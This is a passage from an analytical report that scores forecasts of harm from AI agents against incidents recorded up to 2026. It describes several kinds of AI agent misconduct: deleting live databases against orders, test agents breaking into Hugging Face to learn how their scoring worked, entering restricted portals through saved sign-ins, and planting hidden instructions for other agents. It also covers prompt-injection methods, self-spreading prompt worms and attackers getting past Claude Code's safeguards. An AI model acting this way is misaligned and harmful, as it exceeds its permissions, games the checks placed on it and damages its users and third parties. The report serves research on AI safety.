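"Fully automate computer hacking" is also vague. It might mean that an AI carries out one attack from start to finish, or that it can replace a skilled hacker in any attack. The ambiguity doesn't affect the score, because neither had happened by the end of 2025, but it would matter for a later deadline.

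Three other forecasts on the same scale also turned out as expected. The government thought AI progress was unlikely to slow, better and larger models were almost certain to appear, and open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones. The four forecasts, including the one about hacking, average about 0.05. However, only the hacking forecast is relevant to agents, and the one about better models was too easy to show much skill.

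Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in a January 2024 assessment that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing methods. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, which fits the timing of the intrusions that year.

The Centre was less accurate about who would be able to carry out advanced attacks. It expected such attacks to remain limited to groups with good training data, expertise and money. But the extortionist of August 2025 and the alleged state group of September both used Claude Code, a commercial product. Anthropic had already done the expensive training, so the attackers needed only access to the product and a way around its safeguards.

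Both government assessments concentrated on attackers. The October paper defines a threat as a risk that involves "an actor with intent". It also warns that careless use by a large organisation could leak data or cause a chain of failures, but it describes such accidents in much less detail than the attacks.

Soon after the summit, a report by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, gave more weight to accidents. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*, the researchers consulted more than 50 experts and warned of harm from improper use and experimentation, and from people who take excessive risks because they trust AI too much or fear missing out. Tech Monitor reported that they also expected autonomous agents to increase risks and opportunities in security. The fear of missing out is similar to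 the pressure to deploy that Chan and colleagues described, and either could explain why a company would connect a new coding agent to its only live database.

### Gartner's prediction for 2028

In October 2024 the research and advisory company Gartner predicted that by 2028 a quarter of security breaches at businesses would trace back to the abuse of AI agents, by outsiders or by malicious insiders. This report does not score the prediction because it is not yet due. Since "abuse" implies intent to harm, accidents such as the PocketOS deletion would not count towards it.

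The prediction that a quarter of breaches at businesses will involve the abuse of an agent will be hard to check even in 2028, because it depends on the total number of breaches. The Agent Incident Registry holds 110 records of attacks or attempted attacks in the wild since 2022, but it does not cover breaches unrelated to AI, so a higher count would not show whether the share had reached a quarter.

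Tracing a breach to an agent also requires evidence that companies may not keep. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need the agent's activity logs and details of the tools it used. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and rarely contain such sensitive material. Gartner's figure could therefore turn out too high because nobody identified the agent's role. There is also reason to ask how Gartner arrived at a quarter, because it sells advice to the companies that would worry about the prediction.

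### Which harms did the lists name?

The table compares four of the assessments with the main kinds of harm in the record. "Yes" means the assessment named both the harm and its source. "Harm only" means it named the harm but gave a different source. "Loosely" means it gave a general warning that covers the case without describing it.

| What happened | Kenton and colleagues, 2021 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Chan and colleagues, 2023 | UK government, October 2023 |
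|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes data by mistake | No | No | No | Loosely |
| Agent discloses data | No | Harm only | No | Yes |
| Attacker takes money through an agent | No | Harm only | No | Harm only |
| Agent loses money by mistake | No | No | No | No |
| Person directs an agent to break into organisations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent attacks a named person's reputation | No | Harm only | Loosely | No |
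| Agent breaks in without orders | Loosely | No | Loosely | No |

Some of these marks are debatable. Weidinger and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks for a false article accusing the vice president of a serious crime. This resembles the post about Shambaugh, but the agent's operator denies ordering the post. If he did order it, the mark should be "yes". Stolen money has two marks of "harm only" because those assessments predicted that criminals would use AI to deceive people, whereas in the AIXBT theft the criminal took over an agent that controlled the money.

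The column for Kenton and colleagues has the fewest entries partly because they deliberately excluded malicious use and therefore would not have predicted the intrusions of 2025. The UK government had the advantage of writing more than two years later, after security researchers had named prompt injection.

The four assessments missed data loss, the most common harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Only the UK government mentioned anything similar, in a remark about the unintended consequences of careless use. None of the four included accidental payments. They did much better on crime, where an attacker's motives make the harm easier to imagine.

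### Does a long list predict everything?

A sceptic could object that even the successful entries prove little, because a long enough list will contain whatever happens. Suppose there are *N* kinds of harm, a list names *k* of them, and *m* later occur. A list drawn at random would contain, on average,

*m* × *k* / *N*

of the harms that occurred. In an invented example with 40 possible kinds and seven that occur, a random list of 20 would include 3.5 of them, and a random list of five would include fewer than one. Four correct entries would therefore be unremarkable on the long list and impressive on the short one.

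We can't calculate this for the real lists because nobody knows how many kinds of harm were possible, and the answer depends on how finely we divide them. But the objection clearly applies, at least partly, to the list by Weidinger and colleagues. It includes four of the seven harms in the table if we ignore the source, and the other 17 of its 21 risks have no counterpart in the table. Many of those 17 are harms from chatbots and other text systems, which did occur but are not agent incidents.

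The objection is wrong in one important respect, because the lists, though long, did not contain everything. In the table, 17 of the 28 entries are "no", and only three are "yes" if the right source is also required.

Ranking the risks would have answered the objection to the lists, because readers could then have checked whether the top few entries were the ones that mattered. Weidinger and colleagues did not rank their risks by likelihood, but labelled them "observed" or "anticipated" according to how much evidence existed in 2021. Using these labels as a ranking would have been a mistake, since the cyberattacks and fraud that later involved agents were all labelled "anticipated".

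The UK government ranked three broad groups of AI risks. It expected digital risks, such as cyberattacks and fraud, to be the most likely and to have the greatest impact up to 2025. It expected political risks to become equally significant and physical risks to rise as AI spread into infrastructure. The first agent incidents were digital, but the ranking deserves little credit for this because agents act through computers, so their first incidents were almost bound to be digital.

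Its emphasis on attackers is a better test of its foresight, but whether that emphasis was right depends on which catalogue of incidents is used. Few of the realised harms in ROGUE-AI involved an attacker. In the full Agent Incident Registry, which also includes robots and cases where a person acted on an AI's output, 92 records of attacks in the wild involved realised harm, compared with 87 records of failures without an attacker. Attackers therefore deserved prominent coverage, but accidents needed far more than the few sentences they got.

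The government accurately warned that prompt injection would be among the new weaknesses that AI would bring, but a real risk can still be ranked too high. In ROGUE-AI, prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and these disclosed data in 44 cases. It accounts for almost none of the realised harms, so a company deciding what to fix first might have done better to restrict its agents' access to live data.

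The government also wrote that threats nobody had anticipated would "almost certainly" emerge. This prediction earns no credit because it could hardly have been wrong. Accidental deletion doesn't confirm it, since employees with access to live databases had been wiping them by mistake for decades, which made the threat easy to anticipate. In the same paper, the government correctly said that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, but it applied this principle mainly to criminals and not enough to careless mistakes at work, where it was equally true.

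## Warnings based on laboratory tests and demonstrated attacks

Some researchers forecast harm by making a system fail and publishing the result. Their tests were good evidence that a failure could happen but weak evidence of how often it would. The gap between tests and real harms is widest for prompt injection, which dominates the published demonstrations but accounts for few of the harms.

### Hidden instructions

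In 2022 people were already getting chatbots to ignore their rules by typing cleverly worded messages. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that a stranger, not only the user, could do the same by planting text where an assistant would read it.

The researchers used GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model to build assistants that could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. All the content was fake. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, using pages that nobody else could see, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. In one Bing test, they hid text instructing the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. The chatbot made small talk with a tester posing as a journalist, then asked whether they wrote under a pen name. The attack on Copilot was much less effective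 inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues thought attackers could use prompt injection to steal data, defraud users, break into systems, spread malware, distort search results and block services. They considered these attacks practical with existing technology and wrote that they "might cause immediate harm to users". Prompt injection needed little skill or money, which gave criminals a reason to try it. The researchers did not measure how often the attacks succeeded, although their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

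Later that year, in *Compromising LLMs* (2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, the team said, "We were right." The attacks had been speculative when they wrote the paper, but all of them had since worked on systems such as Bing. These results showed that the team was right about the weakness, but they had attacked only their own test sessions, so by the definitions used here the harm was demonstrated rather than realised.

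### Willison's six months

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped create the web framework Django, also helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023), published on April 14, 2023, he warned that many new applications might be vulnerable and doubted that developers were taking the risk seriously. In a conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk, he considered it a security problem when a model leaks private data or misuses its tools, but not when it says something offensive.

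Most early abuse was of the first kind. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers got it to swear. The Economist described the episode as annoying, according to *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025).

Willison also made a testable forecast. In *AI's Security Crisis*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, he was "very confident" that these weaknesses would cause a headline-grabbing breach within six months. According to the wiki page *Prompt Injection*, he had made this prediction roughly every six months for three years, and it had not come true by early 2026. The number of predictions is approximate because the wiki is a secondary source. Each prediction whose six-month window had ended by early 2026 was wrong about the kind of harm, its source and its timing.

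How badly this reflects on him depends on what "very confident" means. If he gave each of six predictions an 80% chance, the probability of missing all six would be 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000. That figure exaggerates the failure, because the predictions all rested on the same argument and would tend to fail together. But a forecaster whose predictions miss the same deadline several times should lower the probability or lengthen the deadline.

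Willison has also predicted what he calls a "Challenger disaster", most recently in an interview with Lenny's Newsletter. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA engineers knew that some of its seals were unreliable, but each successful launch made the agency more confident. Willison thinks companies are becoming careless about agents in the same way.

Staff at OpenAI let a test continue after learning that its agents were communicating, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face. Willison was right that people would get used to a warning sign, but he expected an outside attacker to exploit their carelessness through prompt injection, which did not cause this break-in.

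### Prompts that copy themselves

Greshake and colleagues had shown that an email assistant could forward malicious text to other assistants, and two research teams built on this in 2024. Lee and Tiwari showed how malicious instructions could pass between agents that work together. Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, and showed that it could spread between email assistants without any action by their users. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) summarises both studies.

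Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, about one in five messages from a compromised assistant compromised a new assistant. When the text passed through a chain of 20 assistants, it kept copying itself and doing its damage almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

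These results show that such a worm is feasible, but it also needs enough victims. Suppose an infected assistant sends *m* messages before somebody cleans it up, a share *q* of the recipients have a vulnerable assistant, and each message to one of them succeeds with probability 0.2. The worm grows only if

0.2 × *m* × *q* > 1.

Every recipient in the laboratory was vulnerable, so six messages from each infected assistant were enough for the infection to spread. If only 1% of recipients had such an assistant, each infected one would have to send more than 500. The experiment measured the 0.2 probability that a message infects a vulnerable assistant, but a real-world forecast depends just as much on *q*, the share of recipients who have one.

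Later demonstrations extended the idea to coding agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 prompt-based attacks, covers three worms, including AgentHopper, which spread through shared code repositories. The worms completed more stages of an attack than any other category in the survey.

In the nearest real event, which involved no criminal, OpenAI's test agents left instructions for one another in a shared store, and those instructions changed what other agents did. In October 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argued that the agents had supplied "the two halves of a worm". His comparison is a reasonable warning about personal assistants that exchange messages. However, the test agents were all trying to pass their tests, whereas a worm must make an agent act against its user.

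In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 tried prompt injection itself. Its failed attack on an open-source project included a bug report with hidden instructions for other people's coding agents. Greshake and colleagues had expected the attacker to be a person.

### Agents that fail on ordinary tasks

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tested whether agents would cause harm when nobody was attacking them. Its 144 test cases cover nine types of risk, including data loss, financial loss and breaches of privacy. In each case, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important.

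One language model acts as the agent. When the agent uses a tool, such as a bank account, a second model simulates the tool's response, so the researchers did not have to build 36 sets of tools. The second model also tries to create situations in which the agent is likely to fail. A third model then scores the session from 0 (severe harm was likely) to 3 (almost no risk). Losing more than $1,000 counts as severe harm, while deleting an unimportant email counts as mild.

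*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 newer models on the same cases, with a different model as the judge. The average safety score was 0.78, where 1 means that mild harm was likely or severe harm was possible. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.89 and GPT-5 scored 1.78, while the other ten scored about 1 or less. ToolEmu's situations are deliberately difficult, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

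In one ToolEmu example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note. The note contains two addresses, and the agent picks the first without asking. Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 transfer was a similar accident, since the agent made an irreversible transfer without confirmation. But Lobstar Wilde probably got the unit wrong, whereas the ToolEmu agent guessed which address the user meant.

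The deletions differ more from ToolEmu's cases. Jason Lemkin had clearly told Replit's agent to change nothing, and the danger in Bruno Lemos's case came from his test settings rather than a vague request. ToolEmu therefore correctly anticipated the harm and its source, but vague requests were only one of the ways agents caused it.

Telling an agent to be careful probably does little when the agent can't see the danger. When Bonagiri and colleagues told agents to stop if they lacked information or could not rule out harm, the average score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness barely fell. Claude 4 Sonnet's score more than doubled, though it stopped in 72% of the cases. In the ROGUE-AI replications, agents still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message repeated an existing rule. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent can see that a request is vague, but in most of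 the harmful sessions that the ROGUE-AI team examined, nothing the agent had read revealed the danger.

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) was a larger test of 16 agents on 2,000 cases, and none scored above 60% for safety. The failures it lists include emailing "John" when the address book contains several Johns, and turning off every fire alarm without considering the risk. It identifies a lack of risk awareness as one of two basic defects, which is close to what the ROGUE-AI team found when it rebuilt real incidents. Warning agents about typical failures helped only a little. Some cases were attacks or requests for harmful text, so the scores do not measure accidents alone.

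### What researchers demonstrated and what happened

The ROGUE-AI catalogue allows a direct comparison, since Wang, Alam and colleagues labelled demonstrated attacks and real harms in the same way.

| Cause | Demonstrated on products | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 76 (85%) | 2 (3%) |
| Another kind of attack | 12 (13%) | 8 (11%) |
| No attacker | 1 (1%) | 62 (86%) |
| Total | 89 | 72 |

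If someone had used the demonstrations to forecast that each real harm had an 85% chance of being a prompt injection, their Brier score would have been 0.70, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Nobody explicitly made this forecast, but a company that planned its defences around published attacks would have been relying on something similar.

Test suites can have the same bias. Kumar and colleagues compared the Agent Incident Registry with InjecAgent, a set of tests from 2024. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, and all 1,054 resulting cases place an attacker's instruction in a tool's response. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and InjecAgent tests none of the ways they happened.

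InjecAgent is meant to measure injection, so this omission is not a mistake, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats a good result as evidence that an agent is safe in general. InjecAgent also has seven times as many cases as ToolEmu. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a review which found that most of 40 such test suites concentrate on risks from outside the agent.

Attacks caused more of the registry's realised harms from AI agents than failures without an attacker did. But the registry has no separate figure for injection, so it cannot confirm that demonstrations pointed to the right kind of attack.

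### Why real injections are rare

The number of publicly known harms from one cause is roughly

*n* × *e* × *s* × *r*,

where *n* is the number of tasks that agents carry out, *e* is the share of tasks that expose an agent to the danger, *s* is the chance that exposure leads to harm, and *r* is the chance that the public learns of the harm. In ROGUE-AI, harms without an attacker outnumber prompt injections by 62 to 2, or 31 to 1. Since *n* is the same for both, the product of the other three must be about 31 times larger for accidents.

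**Better defences** would lower *s*. In the ROGUE-AI replications, the five current models caused harm in an average of 26% of sessions without an attacker and 13% of sessions with injected instructions, a difference of only a factor of 2. But when the team rebuilt 12 published injection attacks on real products, the models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions, or 1.1%. That is lower than the 26% rate by a factor of 23, which would explain most of the gap.

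The higher factor probably overstates the effect of the defences. The replications sometimes lacked product details that the attacks needed, and the injected text reached the model in only 108 of 166 logged sessions. When the team revised the replications and reran eight of the attacks, five worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, and between none and four worked on each of the five current models. Many products from 2025 presumably ran on models that were more vulnerable to injection than those of late 2026, yet few people are known to have been harmed by injection that year either.

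A public challenge also suggests that models have improved. As Willison reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, a developer invited people to extract a secret from his assistant by email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The true success rate would probably be below 0.05% if the attempts had been independent, but they were not. The assistant also had explicit rules against revealing the secret, so other assistants may be weaker.

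Persistent attackers do much better. Willison (2025), in the blog series *Prompt injection*, describes a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a competition with a $20,000 prize fund, human attackers defeated every defence.

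In 2023, Greshake and colleagues told the Black Hat security conference that prompt injection could not be mitigated at all. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, still considered it an unsolved problem in October 2025. But the 2023 claim now looks too strong for defenses in the software around a model. In ROGUE-AI, systems that tracked where data came from prevented harm in all 141 sessions, and modified attacks got past them in only 3 of 62 sessions.

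**Easier routes** would lower *e*, because criminals who have another way in do not need to plant instructions. Eight of the ten attackers who caused real harm in ROGUE-AI used a method other than injection. The AIXBT thief took over the operator's controls, and the extortionist of August 2025 directed his own agent. In many demonstrations, injection is also only one step in the attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes attacks in which injection only gives conventional malware a way in, and only 2 of its 36 cases controlled the victim's system through prompts alone.

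ROGUE-AI lists ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately from its 72 real harms. Of the 82 prompt injections in the catalogue, 76 were demonstrations and 2 caused harm in the wild, so at most four of the ten campaigns could have used injection. Even if all four had real victims, adding them to the real harms would mean injection accounted for only 6 of 76, or 8%.

At least one theft seems to fit the original warning. According to a 2026 report cited by Wang, Alam and colleagues, a trader posted a message in Morse code, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, relayed it to an agent, which then sent out billions of cryptocurrency tokens. In the replication, the five current models did not repeat this mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B did.

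**Unreported harm** would lower *r*, and there is good reason to suspect some. Stolen data is harder to notice than a deleted database because the original stays in place, and 44 of the 76 demonstrated injections disclosed data. Organisations also overlook agents that nobody has directed at them. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found edits by OpenAI's test agents when it searched in the autumn of 2026, months after the first edits in May.

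But unreported harm probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If exposure and success rates were equal, accidents would have to become public 31 times as often as prompt injections. Companies hide accidents too, so a ratio that high seems unlikely, though a smaller one is plausible.

**Researchers' incentives** explain the demonstrations better than they explain the real harms. Security researchers earn attention, and sometimes money, by finding attacks that vendors have to fix. They get less credit for showing that a product resisted an attack, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work, so it is unsurprising that 88 of the 89 demonstrations involve an attacker. But these incentives cannot explain why so few criminals copied the published attacks.

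**Late harm** is the hardest explanation to test, because a large breach could always come next year. If such breaches happened once a year on average, the chance of none in three years would be exp(−3), or about 5%. If they happened once a decade, it would be exp(−0.3), or 74%. Three years without one therefore favour the lower rate by about 15 to 1. The true ratio is smaller, because stealing data through injection requires an agent with access to both private data and the outside world, and few agents had both at the start of that period.

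Nearly all of the increase in ROGUE-AI's incidents in 2026 came from cases without an attacker, so the growth figures do not suggest a sudden wave of attacks so far. Few real injections have been recorded, probably mostly because attackers are scarce and models have improved, and partly because some theft goes unnoticed. The evidence is too thin to say which of these factors matters most.

### Possible or frequent

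The table marks the main warnings against the record up to December 2026.

| Forecast | Kind | Source | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023: injection could steal data, defraud users and break into systems | Right | Right | Not stated |
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023, and the 2024 studies: prompts could spread between agents | Partly right, demonstrated only | No known criminal case | Not stated |
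| ToolEmu, 2023: agents make harmful mistakes on harmless requests | Right | Right | Not stated |
| Willison, repeatedly until early 2026: a headline-grabbing injection breach within six months | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The first two are warnings about what "could" happen, so their marks do not count as successful forecasts. ToolEmu was also likely to get its mark for kind, because its nine types of risk cover most of what an agent could do wrong. Its mark for source is more informative because ToolEmu, unlike InjecAgent and many other tests, did not assume an attacker.

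Demonstrations were very good at showing that a failure was possible. Greshake and colleagues described data theft through an assistant more than two years before researchers showed it on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and ToolEmu tested agents on cryptocurrency transfers more than two years before Lobstar Wilde's mistake. Demonstrations were poor at showing how often a failure would occur, because a test measures *s* under conditions that the researcher chooses. ToolEmu measured frequency no better than the injection studies did, but it pointed to accidents, the more common source of harm in ROGUE-AI. Accidents are more common because ordinary work exposes agents to them every day, while an injection needs somebody to plant the text.

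Researchers could have turned either kind of test into a forecast by estimating *e*. For accidents, they would have needed to find out how many agents could write to live data or move money without approval. For prompt injection, they would have needed to find out how often agents with access to private data read text from strangers, and how many of those strangers were criminals.

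## Which forecasting habits did well and which did badly

Before 2025, it was fairly easy to predict that AI agents would cause some kind of harm, but much harder to predict when. Only seven of the table's 16 entries include a date that can already be checked against the record. Four of those seven missed because their dates were too early. Entries worded with "could" are warnings rather than forecasts. The marks count agents in evaluations.

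| Forecast | Date | Kind | Source | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, Chan and colleagues: systems could reach goals in ways nobody wanted | 2021, 2023 | Not stated | Right | Not stated |
| Schneier: AIs hack systems without being told to | 2021 | Right | Right | Not stated |
| Schneier: finance is the first place this happens | 2021 | Wrong | Right | Not stated |
| Kokotajlo: AIs make dumb mistakes in 2024 | August 2021 | Not stated | Right | Right |
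| Weidinger and colleagues: criminals could use AI for cyberattacks | December 2021 | Right | Right | Not stated |
| AI researchers and expert panels: extinction and large disasters | 2022–2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Karnofsky: AIs break into bank accounts and steal | January 2023 | Partly right | Right | Not stated |
| Greshake and colleagues: injection could steal data, defraud users and break into systems | February 2023 | Right | Right | Not stated |
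| Greshake and colleagues, later studies: prompts could spread between agents | 2023–2024 | Partly right | No known criminal case | Not stated |
| Willison: a headline-grabbing injection breach within six months | Repeatedly, from about 2023 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| BlackBerry poll: a successful attack credited to ChatGPT within a year | 2023 | Partly right | Right | Wrong |
| Metaculus: first significant harm from an agent like Auto-GPT, median May 2024 | May 2023 | Not stated | Unclear | Partly right or wrong |
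| ToolEmu: agents make harmful mistakes on harmless requests | 2023 | Right | Right | Not stated |
| UK government: people use AI for hacking, but AI does not fully automate it by 2025 | October 2023 | Right | Right | Right |
| Metaculus: an AI gains unauthorised access on its own before 2033 (95%) | October 2024 | Right | Right | Right |
| Toews: first real safety incident in 2025 | December 2024 | Partly right | Right | Partly right |

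Twelve of the 16 entries name the right source of harm, but this column hardly separates good habits from bad ones. Misuse, prompt injection and agents' own errors have each caused harm at least once, so almost any source a forecaster named was right. Only two entries are right in all three columns. The UK government's entry mainly predicted that something would not happen, and the 2033 question allowed more than eight years for the event to happen. Excluding evaluation agents would also remove the only confirmed case that supports the 2033 question and Schneier's and Karnofsky's entries.

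### Reasoning from mechanisms and extending trends

Forecasters who started from how a system works often described a harm that later occurred, but put it in the wrong setting or gave no date. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that AI would cause serious harm without anyone attacking it. One reason they gave was reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective but not the purpose behind it. In their invented example, managers tell a program to minimise unplanned outages on a chip factory's packaging line, and it destroys the machines that make the chips.

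OpenAI's agents also missed the purpose of their task when they attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scoring worked. But the brief's other scenarios include blackouts, a toxic gas leak and a mistaken missile launch, and no AI agent has caused anything similar. Arnold and Toner hoped that developers would catch most reward hacking in tests, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The brief is partly right about the kind of harm and right about its source, but it gives no date beyond "the coming years".

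Greshake and colleagues and Willison both started from prompt injection, and their forecasts show the limits of this habit. Greshake and colleagues wrote that attackers could exploit it, and two realised harms in the ROGUE-AI catalogue support this. Willison added a six-month deadline, which repeatedly passed without the harm he predicted. Understanding the weakness helped them predict what could happen, but not how many criminals would try it.

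Buck Shlegeris, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), suspects that OpenAI had not given some of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in any alignment training, meaning training to behave as people intend. If he is right, the break-in would still support Schneier's simpler argument that an AI may reach its goal by a route nobody intended, but it would not be evidence that alignment training fails.

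Extending trends predicted AI's abilities better than the harm it would cause. Kokotajlo's record is the best example. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, written before Google released its Gemini model, called Auto-GPT "pretty bad" but expected agents to become much more capable and useful, which they did. Extending trends sometimes failed for abilities too, as when respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated how good models would become at hacking.

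Forecasters in 2023 could not extrapolate from past harms, because hardly any data existed. The Agent Incident Registry has only one record for 2022. Forecasters therefore had to ask what people would let a more capable agent control, and what would happen when it made a mistake. Kokotajlo gave his fictional assistants access to money and files, and he expected AIs to make "dumb mistakes", but he did not discuss how such mistakes could affect the money or files.

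### Putting a date on harm

The Auto-GPT forecasters and BlackBerry's respondents both expected harm within a year. They counted that year from a tool's arrival, when few people had yet trusted it with anything valuable. The blogger thezvi found in *On AutoGPT* that positive reports about Auto-GPT mostly concerned tasks that GPT-4 or Bing could already do.

Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, explained why agents like this were of little use. Their report, on a workshop that CSET held in May 2024, points out that an agent with some chance of failing at each step is less likely to finish a longer task. If the chance of failure at each step is *f* and the failures are independent, the agent completes *n* steps with probability

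(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If an agent had a 10% chance of failing at each step, it would complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time. Few companies would give such an agent access to a live database, so it would have little opportunity to do damage.

Toner and colleagues concluded that agents would not spread widely without further advances. They expected software engineering to be among the first fields to adopt agents, because developers can quickly check whether an agent's code works. The first confirmed data loss did come from a coding agent, but their report gave no date for wide use or harm.

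Forecasters would have better predicted accidents among customers if they had based the timing of harm on when agents would be widely used, since these accidents followed within months of companies trusting agents with live systems. That method would have failed for the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Four entries in the table include probabilities. The AI researchers and expert panels gave theirs for extinction and large disasters, mostly decades away, so it is too early to score them. The other three came from Metaculus and the UK government. Two of these did well, but they were the easier ones, so they are poor evidence that stating a number makes a forecaster more accurate. But when forecasters do state a number, we can measure their error. The Auto-GPT forecasters' median was 10 to 14 months early,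 depending on which case counts as the first significant harm. We can't do the same for Schneier, who gave no date for financial hacks.

Ranking forecasters by their share of correct marks would favour vague forecasts over specific ones. A warning that something "could" happen can hardly be wrong, whereas Toews lost marks on timing because he named a year.

### Attackers and disasters

Forecasters who assumed that an attacker would cause the harm were right about some of the first serious cases. Weidinger et al. and the UK government expected people to use AI for hacking, and in 2025 people directed agents to break into organisations. The assumption fit harms in general less well, because no attacker was involved in 86% of the realised harms in ROGUE-AI and 42% of those in the registry. Even 42% is high enough that forecasts needed to cover accidents too.

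Assuming an attacker also narrows what developers test. Kumar and colleagues list 12 "surfaces" where an agent system can fail, and InjecAgent's cases cover only three. ToolEmu, which did not assume an attacker, came closer to the most common harms in ROGUE-AI, while Willison, who always expected one, has the worst marks in the table.

Asking only about disasters led to forecasts that scored well but gave little information. For example, the forecast on the billion-dollar question by dschwarz and will_aldred would have scored just as well if agents had deleted a thousand databases in 2024.

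The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) shows how forecasters end up with such questions. The institute first imagined worst-case scenarios, then worked out which trends would have to converge to produce them, and finally wrote questions with Metaculus. This is a sensible way to study nuclear risk, but it will rarely produce questions about accidents that don't lead to something worse.

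The critic in the debate about warning shots after GPT-3 avoided this problem by giving separate probabilities for small, medium and catastrophic harms.

### A baseline from ordinary software accidents

Forecasters could also have treated agents as ordinary software that fails because it has too many permissions and nobody has kept a working backup. In 2023, such a forecaster might have written: "Soon after companies give AI agents access to live systems, agents will repeat accidents that people and scripts already cause. They will delete the wrong data and send money or files to the wrong place." This example was written with hindsight, and no forecast in the table takes this form.

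The necessary examples already existed in 2023. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted live data while connected to the wrong server, and the company then found that its regular backups had not been working. In August 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to send them an interest payment.

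The reconstructed forecast would have been right about the kind, source and timing of the harms. Agents deleted live data at Replit and PocketOS, and Lobstar Wilde sent $441,000 in tokens to a stranger. In another case that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite, Claude Code ran a command that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community. In ROGUE-AI, the two causes that most resemble ordinary software accidents, acting on the wrong target and taking a drastic step without approval, account for 44 of the 72 realised harms (61%). In the registry, the forecast could cover at most 34 of 81 cases (42%), because the others involved attackers or began as research.

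Excess permissions also help explain an incident that sounds more like hacking, in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals. In a reconstruction by Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent's browser already held a saved sign-in. Five current models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but in none of the 30 control sessions.

Even the break-ins during tests involved some familiar failings. IST found that in each of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

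The faulty-script baseline still misses much of what was new. Agents helped a criminal extort 17 organisations, published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected an agent's code, and recruited hundreds of other agents for a break-in.

Its timing is also easier to predict than it looks, because the forecast period starts only when companies give agents access. To name a calendar date, the forecaster would also have had to predict when companies would do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast gives a 90% chance of harm within a year of wide access. It scores 0.01 if the harm happens. If the forecaster saw only a 60% chance of wide access by the end of 2024, the chance of harm by this route by the end of 2025 would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, which scores 0.21 in the same case.

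Hindsight also affects the choice of accidents. A forecaster writing in 2023 might have listed runaway cloud bills, network outages and leaked passwords alongside deleted data, with no obvious reason to put deletion first.

Some people came close to anticipating these harms. Toner and colleagues recommended an "undo" function for agents' actions wherever possible, and wanted agents to recognise which actions they could not reverse. During their workshop, they asked an agent to reserve a book at a particular library in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. They took this as evidence that agents were not yet useful. It was also a harmless example of an agent acting on the wrong target, the most common cause of realised harm in ROGUE-AI.

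### Who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in?

A week after OpenAI announced the break-in, Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, claimed in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected something like it. She called this an "open secret".

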